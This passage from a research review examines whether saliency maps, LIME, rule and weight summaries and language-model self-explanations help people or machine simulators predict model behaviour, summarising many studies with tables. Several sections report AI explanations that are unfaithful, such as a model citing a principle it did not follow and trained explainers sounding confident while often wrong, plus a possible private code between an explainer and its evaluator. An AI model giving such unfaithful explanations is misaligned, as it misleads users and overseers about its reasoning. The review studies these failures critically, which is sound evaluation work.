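Saliency maps can still help people. Müller's review, whose search ended in February 2024, covers 68 studies that measured people's performance with image classifiers, 47 of which compared saliency maps with no explanation. Of those 47, 55% found that the maps improved performance, 70% found no effect and 30% found that they made it worse. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one study could find different effects under different conditions. They don't measure the size of the effects, and only about half of all the studies in the review reported statistical tests.

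How much saliency maps helped people depended most on the task. Maps rarely helped people classify images themselves, whether the images were easy or difficult. They were more useful for answering questions about the classifier, and the evidence was most consistent for finding its biases. In two studies, for example, people who saw maps were less willing to recommend a biased classifier for sale, though they didn't reject it completely. This supports the use of saliency maps but counts against overlap scores, because a map that exposes a bias, like the map of the snow behind the wolves, overlaps little with human marks.

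In several experiments covered by the review, researchers tested this more directly by comparing ordinary maps with maps that highlighted areas people consider irrelevant. The difference had surprisingly little effect on performance. For instance, people estimated the ages of faces about equally well with ordinary and distorted maps. In another study, well-placed maps made people more likely to agree with the classifier whether it was right or wrong.

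In one study, by contrast, participants rated the quality of the maps, and only the highly rated maps improved their performance, while those with low ratings reduced it. If people rate maps by how well they match their own expectations, this is evidence that overlap matters. But participants may have given high ratings to the maps that had helped them, in which case an evaluator could make little use of ratings to predict which maps will help.

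### When overlap is still informative

Overlap is most likely to predict help when the recipient needs to know where to look and the human marks show the right place. Müller found consistent benefits when people learning to tell similar categories apart, such as species of birds, received maps as feedback during training. They later classified new images more accurately, even though they no longer had the maps. For this kind of training, overlap should be measured against an expert's marks, since a beginner's would only reflect what the beginner already knows.

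Müller also discusses research on visual inspection that supports this. Correct highlights reliably help people find a target such as a tumour, but incorrect ones lead them to miss targets or report ones that aren't there. Overlap with an expert's outline is therefore a useful measure of whether a highlighting tool points to the right place, but it doesn't measure whether the tool explains its own decision.

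A low score can also give a developer reason to look more closely, as it did for the classifier that relied on artefacts in photographs of skin. If Yang and colleagues are right, overlap with the recipient's own marks predicts how convincing a map will be. That is useful too, but if the model makes many mistakes, a convincing map might be a reason for caution.

### An experiment that could settle the question

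Existing studies rarely separate how closely a map resembles human marks from how accurately it describes the model. An experiment using the captioned pictures could separate the two. The experimenters would train one network to recognise cabs by the vehicle and another to recognise them by the caption, then remove each cue in turn to confirm which one each network relies on. Participants would see the same photographs with a map highlighting the vehicle, a map highlighting the caption or no map. The vehicle map would overlap heavily with human marks in every case, but it would be accurate only for the first network.

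Some captions would have to be wrong, so that the second network made mistakes. Participants would judge whether each label was right, and then predict, without a map, what the network would do if the caption changed. Collecting twenty answers per photograph instead of two would reduce the noise enough that, on the earlier assumptions, a true correlation of 0.35 would appear as about 0.33.

If resemblance to human marks helps by itself, the vehicle map should improve people's answers about both networks. If only faithfulness matters, each map should help with the network it describes and mislead people about the other. If overlap mainly measures persuasion, the vehicle map should make people accept more of the second network's labels, including the wrong ones. The experimenters would still need to repeat the comparison with a dozen or so real explainers to learn whether average overlap helps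 in choosing among them.

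## Do explanations let people predict what a model will do?

In most of the studies of overlap, people judged whether a label was right, which they could often do by looking at the photograph. To predict a model's output, they need to know something about the model, at least for the inputs it gets wrong. If explanations help laypeople understand a model, they should make these predictions more accurate.

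### Learning by watching the model

People can get much better at predicting a model without any explanation. Chandrasekaran, Prabhu and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Do Explanations make VQA Models more Predictable to a Human?*, using a model that answers questions about photographs and has some odd tendencies. When asked the colour of a small object, it may name the dominant colour of the whole picture, and it often answers "no" to "Is it raining?" whatever the picture shows. Each of the 280 online workers in the study saw one question paired with 100 photographs, 50 for training and 50 for the test. Some workers predicted whether the model would answer correctly, and others predicted its exact answer.

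| | Predicting whether the answer is correct | Predicting the exact answer |
|---|---|---|
| Simple rule | 58.3% (always guess "correct") | 31.4% (always give that question's most common answer) |
| People without feedback | 62.7% | 21.3% |
| People with feedback during training | 75.8% | 51.1% |

Feedback after each training example raised people's accuracy by 13.09 points when predicting whether the model would be correct and by 29.84 points when predicting its exact answer. Some of this gain came from learning the model's vocabulary. For example, it answers "What time is it?" with "daytime" rather than a clock time. But knowing only the most common answer to each question would have given 31.4% accuracy, so people who reached 51.1% had also learned how the answer depends on the picture.

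Chandrasekaran and colleagues found that explanations made no statistically significant difference to how well people predicted the model's behavior. They tested attention maps, Grad-CAM heatmaps and bars showing the model's confidence in its top five answers, without naming the answers. They showed these alongside feedback, during training only, and to people who had no feedback.

The heatmaps contained some useful information. A small network that received the question and the Grad-CAM map predicted the model's failures 73% of the time, compared with 65% for one that received the question and a numerical summary of the photograph. But the network had learned from a large collection of questions, and the pattern may be too faint for a person to find in 50 examples. When the researchers tried the task themselves, they found it easy to imagine patterns in the explanations.

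### Testing people before and after

Hase and Bansal tried to isolate the effect of explanations. Their 32 participants were not laypeople but undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, a background the researchers wanted because some of the explanations involved conditional probabilities. One model classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted from a table of facts about a person whether they earned more than $50,000 a year.

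In the forward test, students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for inputs outside that set. This first round provided a baseline. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted again, still for inputs outside the set. Students had to answer every item. Letting them skip some would have made an explainer whose rules rarely apply look better than it was.

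The remaining precaution stopped students from succeeding by guessing the true label. The review classifier was right 81% of the time, so a student who knew nothing about it but judged every review correctly would have predicted 81% of its outputs. Hase and Bansal chose test items so that the model classified half of them correctly, which reduced that student's score to 50%. In the counterfactual test, the edit changed the model's output half the time.

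The study compared LIME with four other explainers. Anchor gives a rule under which the model almost always makes the same prediction. The prototype method uses a network that classifies an input by its most similar stored example, and shows that example. The decision-boundary method shows a series of edits that eventually changes the prediction. The composite method combines these three with LIME. The table shows how many percentage points students' accuracy changed after they saw explanations. It groups the same responses both by type of data and by type of test. An asterisk marks a statistically significant change.

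| Explainer | Text | Tables | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3* | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | +9.5* |
| Decision boundary | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
| Composite | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

LIME added 11.25 points on tables (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20), and prototypes added 9.53 points in counterfactual tests (about 1 to 18). The other 18 changes were indistinguishable from zero. Even the two gains are uncertain, because their intervals are wide and one false positive among 20 comparisons would not be surprising. The study was also too small to rule out useful effects elsewhere. For example, the interval for the composite's effect in counterfactual tests runs from −2 to 17 points.

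The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the system "thought what it did". These ratings poorly predicted whether an explanation would help. On text, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 points. The composite received some of the highest ratings but had no clear benefit.

In one of the failures, the model called "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events" positive. It called an edited version negative, in which the film was "teary" and "vibrant with devoid events". After seeing explanations, students got only 7 of 13 predictions right. Anchor's explanation was that the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive prediction, which didn't help once the edit had removed that word. This suggests that people need to know what a decision depended on to predict the effect of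 an edit, and they can't learn that from a rule about what is sufficient for the decision.

### Taking the explanations away from laypeople

The same students always made their predictions without explanations first, so practice could have improved their second round. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) raise this objection in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, and avoid the problem in their own study by giving each person only one condition. The students' results changed little in most conditions, which suggests that practice didn't matter much.

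Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people online, and their three main analyses cover the 723 who passed the screening. Participants studied five images with the classifier's predictions and predicted its output for seven new ones, then did this twice more with different images. Some saw a saliency map with each image they studied, but nobody saw maps when making predictions. Hase and Bansal's students had found it hard to remember what they had learned, so Colin and colleagues let participants look back at the examples.

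Their measure divides the accuracy of people who learned from $K$ explained examples, $\psi^{(K)}$, by the accuracy of people who learned from the same examples without explanations, $\psi^{(0)}$:

$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the classifier's output, whether or not it is correct. The overall Utility is the area under the curve of these ratios as $K$ grows, scaled so that 1 means no benefit. On photographs of huskies and wolves, for example, people who learned with Grad-CAM predicted the output correctly 77.6%, 85.7% and 84.1% of the time in the three tests, compared with 55.7%, 66.2% and 62.9% for people without explanations. The ratios are 1.39, 1.29 and 1.34, and Grad-CAM's Utility is 1.34.

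The husky and wolf classifier relied on the background, as did the one that recognised wolves by the snow. The leaf classifier distinguished two plant families that laypeople can't tell apart by shape. The fox classifier often confused kit foxes with red foxes, and half the examples were misclassifications. The control map does not depend on the classifier, as in Nguyen and colleagues' study. An asterisk marks a result significantly better than no explanation.

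| Map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

The husky result is the best evidence so far that laypeople can learn from a saliency map. The participants were ordinary online workers, unlike the graduate students in the original snow experiment, and they had to apply what they learned to new pictures. The control map didn't help them, so the benefit came from what the real maps showed about the classifier.

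The leaf results are better than they look, because the highest possible Utility is lower when people already predict well on their own. People averaged 62% without explanations on the huskies and 75% on the leaves, so perfect predictions would have scored only 1.62 and 1.33. Compared with no explanations, Grad-CAM reduced errors by about 54% on the huskies, and SmoothGrad reduced them by about 40% on the leaves.

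None of the saliency maps helped people predict how the classifier would label the foxes. Colin and colleagues suspect that this is because a map shows which part of an image mattered to the decision, but not what about that part mattered. Highlighted snow is clear enough, but a highlighted ear could matter for its shape, width or colour, and both kinds of fox have ears. To test this, they measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that maps were less useful when the regions were more alike. This fits their explanation, but they had only three tasks, so something else about the foxes could be responsible.

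### Faithfulness and simplicity

Colin and colleagues found that the faithfulness of maps, measured with a deletion test much like comprehensiveness, didn't predict Utility. On the huskies and leaves, the least useful maps were among the most faithful by this measure.

Baer, Zhang and colleagues found in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) that faithfulness matters when nothing else varies. They showed 200 people wavy curves that an AI supposedly sorted into two classes, depending on whether a peak or a valley had been added at a random point. The curves had many other peaks and valleys, so people needed a heatmap to know where to look. The experimenters used no real AI, so they could set exactly how accurate the heatmap was. They moved the highlighted region to cover 100%, 85%, 70% or 55% of the part that determined the class. After 20 training curves with feedback, people predicted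 the class of 20 more with a heatmap but no feedback.

| Share of the right region covered | Predictions correct |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the explanations were almost useless once they missed 30% of the region. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive, and the drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference. Faithfulness scores could therefore fail to predict usefulness, because small differences between two good explainers, or between two bad ones, may not affect people. Colin and colleagues' maps also differed in how they looked, and the deletion test is only an indirect measure of faithfulness.

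Some participants predicted very well with perfect heatmaps, but many others stayed near chance. Part of the reason may be a trade-off that Colin and colleagues describe between completeness and comprehensibility. The most useful explanation should fall between a full list of the network's weights and an account so simple that it leaves out what matters. They estimated each heatmap's complexity by how well it compressed as an image file. Simpler maps were more useful on the huskies, but there was no clear pattern on the leaves. The curves can't test the trade-off, because every heatmap there was about equally simple, but they show that a simple, accurate explanation can still fail to help some people.

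### Rules or weights

The best format may depend on what the model does. In *Rules or Weights?*, Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) compared two ways of summarising a whole model for 340 people recruited online. One model predicted wine quality from chemistry, and the other predicted whether mushrooms were edible. A weights explanation multiplies each attribute by a number and adds the results, and the sign of the total gives the prediction. A rules explanation is a decision tree. One path through the wine tree goes from alcohol above 11 to a low "vinegar taint", then to sulphates above 0.5.

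People first predicted the model's output for 40 cases and received feedback each time. In some cases they could see the explanation on the screen, and in others they had to remember it.

| | Wine, explanation visible | Wine, from memory | Mushrooms, explanation visible | Mushrooms, from memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 74.8% | 63.9% | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Weights | No significant difference from memory | 72.3% | 65.6% | No significant difference from visible |

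Rules were easy to follow but hard to remember. A person who forgets one threshold can take the wrong branch, but someone using weights who remembers only that alcohol counts in a wine's favour can still make a reasonable guess. Rules did better than weights on mushrooms when people could see the explanation, probably because mushroom attributes combine less additively and the tree was slightly smaller. Weights did better on wine when people had to rely on memory.

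Participants then did counterfactual simulation in its original form, choosing one attribute to change in order to change the model's prediction. On wine, people given weights succeeded 43.6% of the time, compared with 26.8% for people given rules. The two groups did not differ significantly on mushrooms.

Everyone in the study learned from an explanation, so the results show which format worked better but not how much either helped. The results may also overstate how well laypeople in general would do, because Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people who failed a simple comprehension check.

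### When a language model explains itself

A language model can answer a question and then write a fluent explanation of its answer. Such explanations are easier to read than a heatmap and can state a general principle that a reader could apply to other questions. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, published in January, Hong and Roth (2026) tested whether these explanations help people predict what the model will do.

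The experimenters used yes-or-no questions that require some background knowledge, such as "Did Aristotle use a laptop?" Each of 28 volunteers saw a question, the answer from GPT-4 (a model from 2023) and a follow-up question, and guessed how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They also guessed after reading GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, which was either step-by-step reasoning written before the answer or a justification written afterwards. The experimenters produced follow-up questions in seven ways, for instance by replacing "car" with "sports car" or by adding a relevant fact.

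With explanations, people's accuracy in predicting the model rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, and their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is about 15 more correct guesses out of 700, which could easily be chance. Hong and Roth conclude that self-explanations help people predict the model, but the increase in confidence is much clearer than the increase in accuracy. Accuracy also depended far more on the kind of follow-up question than on the explanation. Before seeing explanations, people guessed correctly on 36% of the questions that reversed an assumption and 82% of those that changed a word such as "all" to "some".

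The volunteers' written reasons show how explanations helped and misled them. Volunteers predicted best when an explanation included a criterion that also determined the answer to the follow-up question. For example, one volunteer read that the US school lunch programme offers free or cheaper lunches to eligible students, and used this to predict how the model would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. But a persuasive detail sometimes led people to give up a correct guess. One volunteer came to expect that the model would call police work dangerous after reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

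Language models doing the volunteers' task appeared to benefit much more. Averaged over the conditions, the gain was about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These averages include explanations from two other models, so they aren't directly comparable with the human result. Before it received explanations, the weaker judge was right only 40.5% of the time on one set of yes-or-no questions. That is worse than chance, so it was probably declining to guess in many cases, and some of its improvement may just come from guessing more often.

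Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, studied 18 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, with language models as the only recipients. The explained model judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, and the recipient predicted its judgement of a real patient who differed in at most two characteristics. Explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. Because the recipients were often right without them, Mayne and colleagues also report the share of the possible improvement:

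$$\text{NSG} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the recipient's accuracy with or without the explanation. This "normalised simulatability gain" ranged from 11% to 37%, so the best explanations fixed about a third of the wrong predictions.

Between 5% and 15% of the explanations misled every recipient. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve, so anyone who had relied on that principle would have predicted its choice incorrectly.

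Results are less encouraging for unusual behaviour and mistakes, which people most often want explained. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) found that ordinary models' explanations of such behaviour did not help recipients. Training the models to explain themselves better helped weaker recipients but hurt stronger ones, because the explanations became specific and confident but were often wrong.

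### Whether a correct prediction shows understanding

People can often predict a model's output just by knowing the right answer. Balanced test items, like Hase and Bansal's, remove most of that advantage because the model gets about half of them wrong. Balancing also makes the test less like ordinary use, where most models are right far more often, but without it a high score would be very little evidence that the explanations helped.

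An explanation can also teach the recipient about the task instead of the model. If a model's reasoning about a passage contains the relevant facts, those facts should help someone predict any competent model. Hong and Roth tested this in their later study of questions about passages, using a language model as the recipient. Step-by-step reasoning from one model raised the recipient's accuracy by 24.0 points when predicting that model and by an average of 18.2 points when predicting others, so most of the benefit was not specific to the model that produced the reasoning.

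Mayne and colleagues ran a similar check by replacing each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer. The replacements provided around nine-tenths of the original benefit. The model's own explanations were still better for every model family, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. This difference is the best evidence that a model's explanations contain information about it that an outsider couldn't supply, but it is much smaller than the headline figure of up to 37%.

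People can also make correct predictions while holding a false belief about the model. When Baer and colleagues asked participants to describe the pattern the AI used, some who had predicted accurately described the wrong one. They may have used the right pattern without being able to describe it, or they may have found a different pattern that happened to work on these curves. A test with only one kind of curve can't show which is true. Participants' ratings of the explanations weren't a reliable guide either, since they were related to accuracy only when the heatmaps were fully correct.

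People may also use shortcuts. In interviews before their main study, Rawshan and colleagues found that some people changed whichever attribute had seemed to work earlier, such as alcohol, without considering the wine in front of them. The researchers' simulation of how people reason suggests that participants with rules did this in about 43% of the trials where they had to change a prediction. Because the shortcut sometimes succeeds, we can't tell from a score that counts only successes whether people used it or reasoned about the model.

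Mayne and colleagues nevertheless treat predictive help as a test of faithfulness, because a faithful explanation should make a model's behaviour on similar inputs easier to anticipate. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, argues that this kind of inference goes too far. Wang is writing about language models that explain human decisions, and distinguishes predicting a decision and giving a plausible rationale for it from explaining what produced it. A system could predict accurately and give persuasive rationales that have nothing to do with how the person decided. Similarly, in experiments where researchers secretly switched the outcome of a choice, participants gave convincing reasons for choices they hadn't made.

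The argument applies fairly well to models. Consider a classifier that identifies wolves by the snow in the photo. If a narrator explained its decisions by describing each wolf's muzzle, people would usually predict its output correctly, but they would be wrong about a husky in the snow.

Wang proposes stating exactly what an explanation claims about the decision, then collecting evidence that would differ if a rival account were true. In the wolf example, that means varying the animals and the snow separately. Counterfactual tests can do this, so they can give better evidence of understanding than forward tests, but only if the experimenter chooses edits that distinguish between the rival accounts. Hase and Bansal's edits were random, and Mayne and colleagues took theirs from whatever similar cases the data contained. Mayne and colleagues are right that an explanation must have captured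 something about the model if it consistently helps predict the effects of well-chosen edits. But it may not describe the model's internal process, since different processes can respond to the same edits in the same way.

Being able to predict a model's decisions may be enough for some laypeople. A loan applicant who can reliably tell which changes would get the loan approved has most of what they need, even if they can't describe the model's calculations. Someone deciding whether to accept a model's advice needs more, because being able to predict the advice doesn't tell them whether to believe it. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) compared people who did an artificial task, predicting a system's output, with people who made actual decisions with the system's help. Findings about trust and preferences from the prediction task didn't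 carry over to the decision task, where how people felt about the system also didn't predict how well they decided.

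## Can a machine take the layperson's place in the test?

Colin and colleagues gathered data from 1,150 people to compare six saliency maps on three tasks. Researchers often want to compare dozens of explainers on several models and datasets, and few can pay for a study that large each time. Many therefore give the test to a machine recipient, which answers for a fraction of a cent. Another laboratory can also rerun the program and should get much the same result.

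The program needs to rank the explainers as people would, and preferably to show large gaps where people do. Its scores don't have to match people's, because a program that scored 20 points higher than people with every explainer would still identify the best one.

### The same words for people and a program

The communication success rates (CSRs) discussed earlier came from a linear model in the layperson's place. Treviso and Martins also ran the test with people, on 200 film reviews from IMDB and 200 premise-and-hypothesis pairs from SNLI. Two annotators per dataset guessed the label from each message, which was shown as a shuffled cloud of words. For SNLI, they also saw the full hypothesis. They didn't know which explainer had chosen the words, and could tick a box if they were unsure. Treviso and Martins thank colleagues in the acknowledgements for taking part, so the annotators were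 probably researchers rather than laypeople.

The table gives CSRs in percent for explainers of the same classifier. In the last row, people chose the words to explain the true label, so the recipient had to name that label instead of the classifier's decision.

| Explainer | IMDB: people | IMDB: program | SNLI: people | SNLI: program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 73.50 | 84.50 | 65.75 | 72.50 |
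| Erasure | 89.25 | 94.00 | 72.50 | 73.50 |
| Softmax attention | 89.25 | 93.00 | 72.00 | 76.50 |
| Trained jointly with the program | 96.75 | 98.50 | 58.00 | 93.50 |
| Human highlights | – | – | 83.25 | 83.50 |

The program substituted fairly well for people in comparing gradient with attention. Both kinds of recipient did better with attention on both datasets, but the difference was smaller with the program. On IMDB, attention beat gradient by 15.75 points with people and 8.5 with the program. The difference may have been smaller because the program had trained on gradient messages and learned what their words tended to indicate, whereas people relied on the ordinary meaning of words like "horrible". The differences between attention and erasure are too small to support a firm conclusion with 200 items.

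On IMDB, the jointly trained explainer ranked first with both the program and people. On SNLI, it was still far ahead with the program but ranked last with people, who ticked "unsure" for 65% of its messages, compared with 25% for attention. The shortness of its messages can't explain this result, because the human highlights also averaged 2.8 words and people recovered 83.25% of the labels from them.

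A private code between the explainer and the program would explain this result. On IMDB, they ended up using words that people also understand, such as "great" and "excellent" for the documentary about Mardi Gras beads. SNLI has no similar set of words that usually go with one label.

But the gap doesn't prove that the code was arbitrary. The program might have learned real regularities in the classifier's behaviour that people had no chance to learn, since they got no practice with the messages. Giving people practice with feedback would help to test this, because they should be able to pick up a simple regularity. The good result on IMDB shows only that people could read the messages. An explainer that sends "great" for every positive decision would be just as readable if the classifier had relied on something else.

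People also had more trouble than the program with long messages. One of the rationalizers sent an average of 39 words per film review. The program recovered 93.5% of the decisions from these words, while people recovered only 79%. The program is a linear model, so it can add up 39 weights as easily as five, but a person has to guess which of the 39 shuffled words belong together.

People also tended to give their own answer instead of predicting the classifier's. With attention messages on SNLI, they named the true label 82.75% of the time but the classifier's decision only 72%. The program matched the classifier's decision more often (76.5%) than the true label (71.5%) because it had trained on the classifier's decisions. The test left out pairs whose true label was "neutral", which may have widened the gap for people if the classifier sometimes answered "neutral" anyway.

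### Screening explanations before a user study

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) checks machine recipients against people more systematically. Its method, SimEvals, starts from a planned user study. The researcher specifies what a participant would see and the correct answer, then trains a separate program, called an agent, for each kind of explanation. If the agent with one kind of explanation answers new questions much more accurately than the other agents, that explanation contains information a participant could in principle use.

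They tried this on three tasks. For forward simulation, they compared the agents with Hase and Bansal's students. For each of the other two, they recruited 80 online workers, 20 for each kind of explanation. The workers practised on 15 questions with feedback, then answered 15 without it. In the counterfactual task, the workers had to say whether the model's output would rise if one feature increased. In the data-fault task, they had to say whether someone had corrupted the model's training data by replacing some people's ages with the average age.

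SHAP is the credit-dividing method that TalkToModel also uses. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate effect for each feature. The figures are percentages of correct answers. The agents in the first two tasks had 16 training examples, and those in the third had 1,000 data points per question.

| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2 | 81.9 |
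| | Anchor | 89.2 | 75.8 |
| | None | 82.3 | 70.7 |
| Counterfactual | LIME | 94.5 | 69.4 |
| | GAM | 53.5 | 45.7 |
| | SHAP | 52.5 | 41.4 |
| | None | 55.6 | 48.6 |
| Data fault | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |

The scores are far apart, but the agents picked out the same explanations as the people did. Random guessing would match the people's order in the first task one time in six, their winner in the second one time in four, and their top two in the third one time in six. It would match all three less than 1% of the time.

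The first of those matches is weaker evidence than the two new studies, in which people and agents had the same information. The students' scores have margins of error of 7 to 9 points, so their true order is uncertain. More importantly, the agents could see an explanation of each test item, whereas Hase and Bansal withheld explanations from the students during the test. An agent could work out the answer largely by adding up LIME's weights, since LIME fits them to the explained model's outputs. With 100 training examples, the agent given LIME was right every time.

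The agents also can't show whether an explanation misleads people. With SHAP on the counterfactual task, people were right only 41.4% of the time, and the 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 50%. They may have assumed that a positive score means that increasing the feature would increase the output, which isn't necessarily true of SHAP. An agent has no such assumption, and scored about the same as guessing. However, people shown no explanations did no better than guessing either, and the difference between them and the people shown SHAP was not significant.

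Chen and colleagues advise researchers to use SimEvals to choose which explanations to test with people, and to ignore small differences between agents.

### Language models as recipients

A SimEvals agent needs training on each kind of explanation, but a language model can already read English and follow the instructions a human participant would get. Researchers therefore don't have to train it together with the explainer, which removes the easiest way for the two to develop a private code.

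*Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) tested how well language models could reproduce one existing study with people, by Lenart Celar and Ruth Byrne. In that study, an app judged whether drivers were over the alcohol limit or whether an unfamiliar chemical was safe. Participants read explanations of the app's decisions, rated how helpful the explanations were, then predicted new decisions and said how confident they felt. Some explanations gave the cause of a decision and others described what would have changed it.

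Seven language models took the participants' place. The two best matched six of the nine statistical conclusions, including all of those about prediction, but did less well on those about confidence. The models' scores also differed from people's, especially for the chemicals. Larger models did not always match people better; for example, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model did better than the 70-billion-parameter version.

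This is encouraging for tests that use prediction, but it covers one study and two similar kinds of explanation. The study also came out before some of the models' training ended, so those models may have seen its results.

*ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) cites this work in support of a much larger evaluation, which compares explanations based on concepts. These concepts are patterns in a classifier's internal numbers, and each appears as a short list of the words that activate it most. A language model called the simulator reads the important concepts and a description of the task. It may also study 20 texts with the classifier's decisions. It then predicts the classifier's decisions on 20 new texts, which come without explanations. The classifier is wrong about half of the 40 texts.

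Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 versions of this test for about $7, using GPT-4o mini as the simulator, and treated each version as a vote on which method was better. Two Gemini models gave the same ranking of the seven conditions, except that each swapped one pair of adjacent conditions.

That makes the ranking repeatable, but three language models could produce similar rankings that differ from people's. Poché and colleagues acknowledge that they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

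### Two ways around the explanation

In September, Poché and a partly different team published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. The broad ranking held up with new classifiers and a new simulator, but the replication casts doubt on what the ranking measures.

The simulators could often do well by classifying the texts themselves. Given only a description of the task and the names of the classes, with no examples or explanations, they scored above 0.7 on several datasets. Since the classifier was wrong about half the texts, a simulator that always gave the true label would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, a simulator must have matched at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.7$. Presumably both gave the same wrong label to many texts, such as a physician's biography that reads like a surgeon's.

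The problem was clearest with film reviews. Without explanations, all four simulators named the true label more than 90% of the time, so they agreed with the classifier on only about half the reviews. Telling one simulator to reproduce the classifier's output even when it disagreed generally lowered its scores.

For three of the four simulators, concepts typically added only one to three percentage points, and written justifications gave no reliable gain. The fourth, Llama, did worse with explanations. The content of the explanations often mattered little. One method described the concept most relevant to dentists with words such as "D.D.S.", "Dentistry" and "teeth", while another offered "Scholarship", "Professor" and "Faculty" as evidence *against* "dentist". Yet both methods averaged 0.712 on the texts about dentists, physicians and surgeons.

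People take this shortcut too. The SNLI annotators named the true label more often than the classifier's decision. But a language model may be much better at the task than a layperson. For example, an explanation might help a person who can't tell two plant families apart, but not a simulator that already can.

*ConSim* had already tried to block this shortcut by hiding the class names. "Surgeon" became "Class_0", and the simulator had to work out from the examples and explanations what Class_0 meant. Explanations then helped much more. The replication shows that hiding the names creates a second shortcut, because an explanation can score well by revealing them.

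To test this, the researchers added an "explanation" that gave only each class's name as its concept. It reveals that Class_0 means "surgeon" but not why the classifier calls anyone a surgeon. When the class names were hidden, it beat every real method, scoring 2.2 points above the best of them and 13.8 points above no explanation. It did no better than giving no explanation when the names were visible. Disguising the name wouldn't solve the problem, because "D.D.S." and "teeth" reveal the class "dentist" almost as well. Some of the real methods' success with hidden names may therefore also come from revealing what the classes are.

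The replication recommends including this kind of leaking explanation in every test with hidden names. If a method can't beat it, there is no evidence that the method conveys anything about the classifier beyond the names. To limit the first shortcut, researchers should include more of the classifier's errors than would normally occur and use tasks that a simulator can't easily solve from what it already knows. Explanations helped most on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance. Researchers should also use several simulators, report their results separately and state how large the gains are, since a statistically significant gain can be tiny.

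The simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and did not reason before answering, so these results may not hold for the strongest current models. A stronger model might follow an explanation more closely, or classify the texts better on its own.

### Which explanations help a language model

Hong and Roth's later study of questions about passages, published in June, compared explanations that name influential parts of a passage with explanations written by the model itself. It used machine recipients and had no human participants. The main recipient was GPT-5-mini, with DeepSeek-R1 as a check, and a separate test used smaller trained models.

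The table shows how many percentage points each kind of explanation added to GPT-5-mini's share of exact matches when it predicted the answer to a second question. The figures are averages over three explained models.

| Explanation | Gain |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 21.5 |
| The most influential sentence | 13.8 |
| The most influential sentence and its key words | 8.6 |
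| Justification written after the answer | 3.5 |
| The influential evidence, reworded by a language model | 2.1 |
| The most influential words only | −0.3 |

DeepSeek-R1 also gained most from step-by-step reasoning. Among the attribution methods, it gained most from whole sentences. One example suggests why reasoning helped. The model being explained was asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, and it declined to answer because the passage mentioned only an Office of *Western* Medicine. GPT-5-mini at first predicted that the model would give a date, but correctly predicted the refusal after reading a rationale that pointed out the mismatch.

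This table can't be read as a ranking for laypeople. Rewording the evidence made it more fluent but much less useful to GPT-5-mini, which can handle a stilted template. A person might find the template hard to follow and do better with the fluent version. For the attribution methods, GPT-5-mini's results also disagreed with those of the trained student models, although Hong and Roth could compare only a few values for each method.

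Their January study did test people, but not laypeople, since Hong and Roth had recruited students, most of whom used language models frequently.

### When the machine judges the answer

Some evaluations ask a machine to judge whether an AI's answer is correct rather than to predict the answer. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how an explanation can distort this test. It reports results for 14 models that can process both pictures and text. Each model saw a picture, a question about it and a proposed answer, and the conditions differed only in whether an explanation supporting the answer was included.

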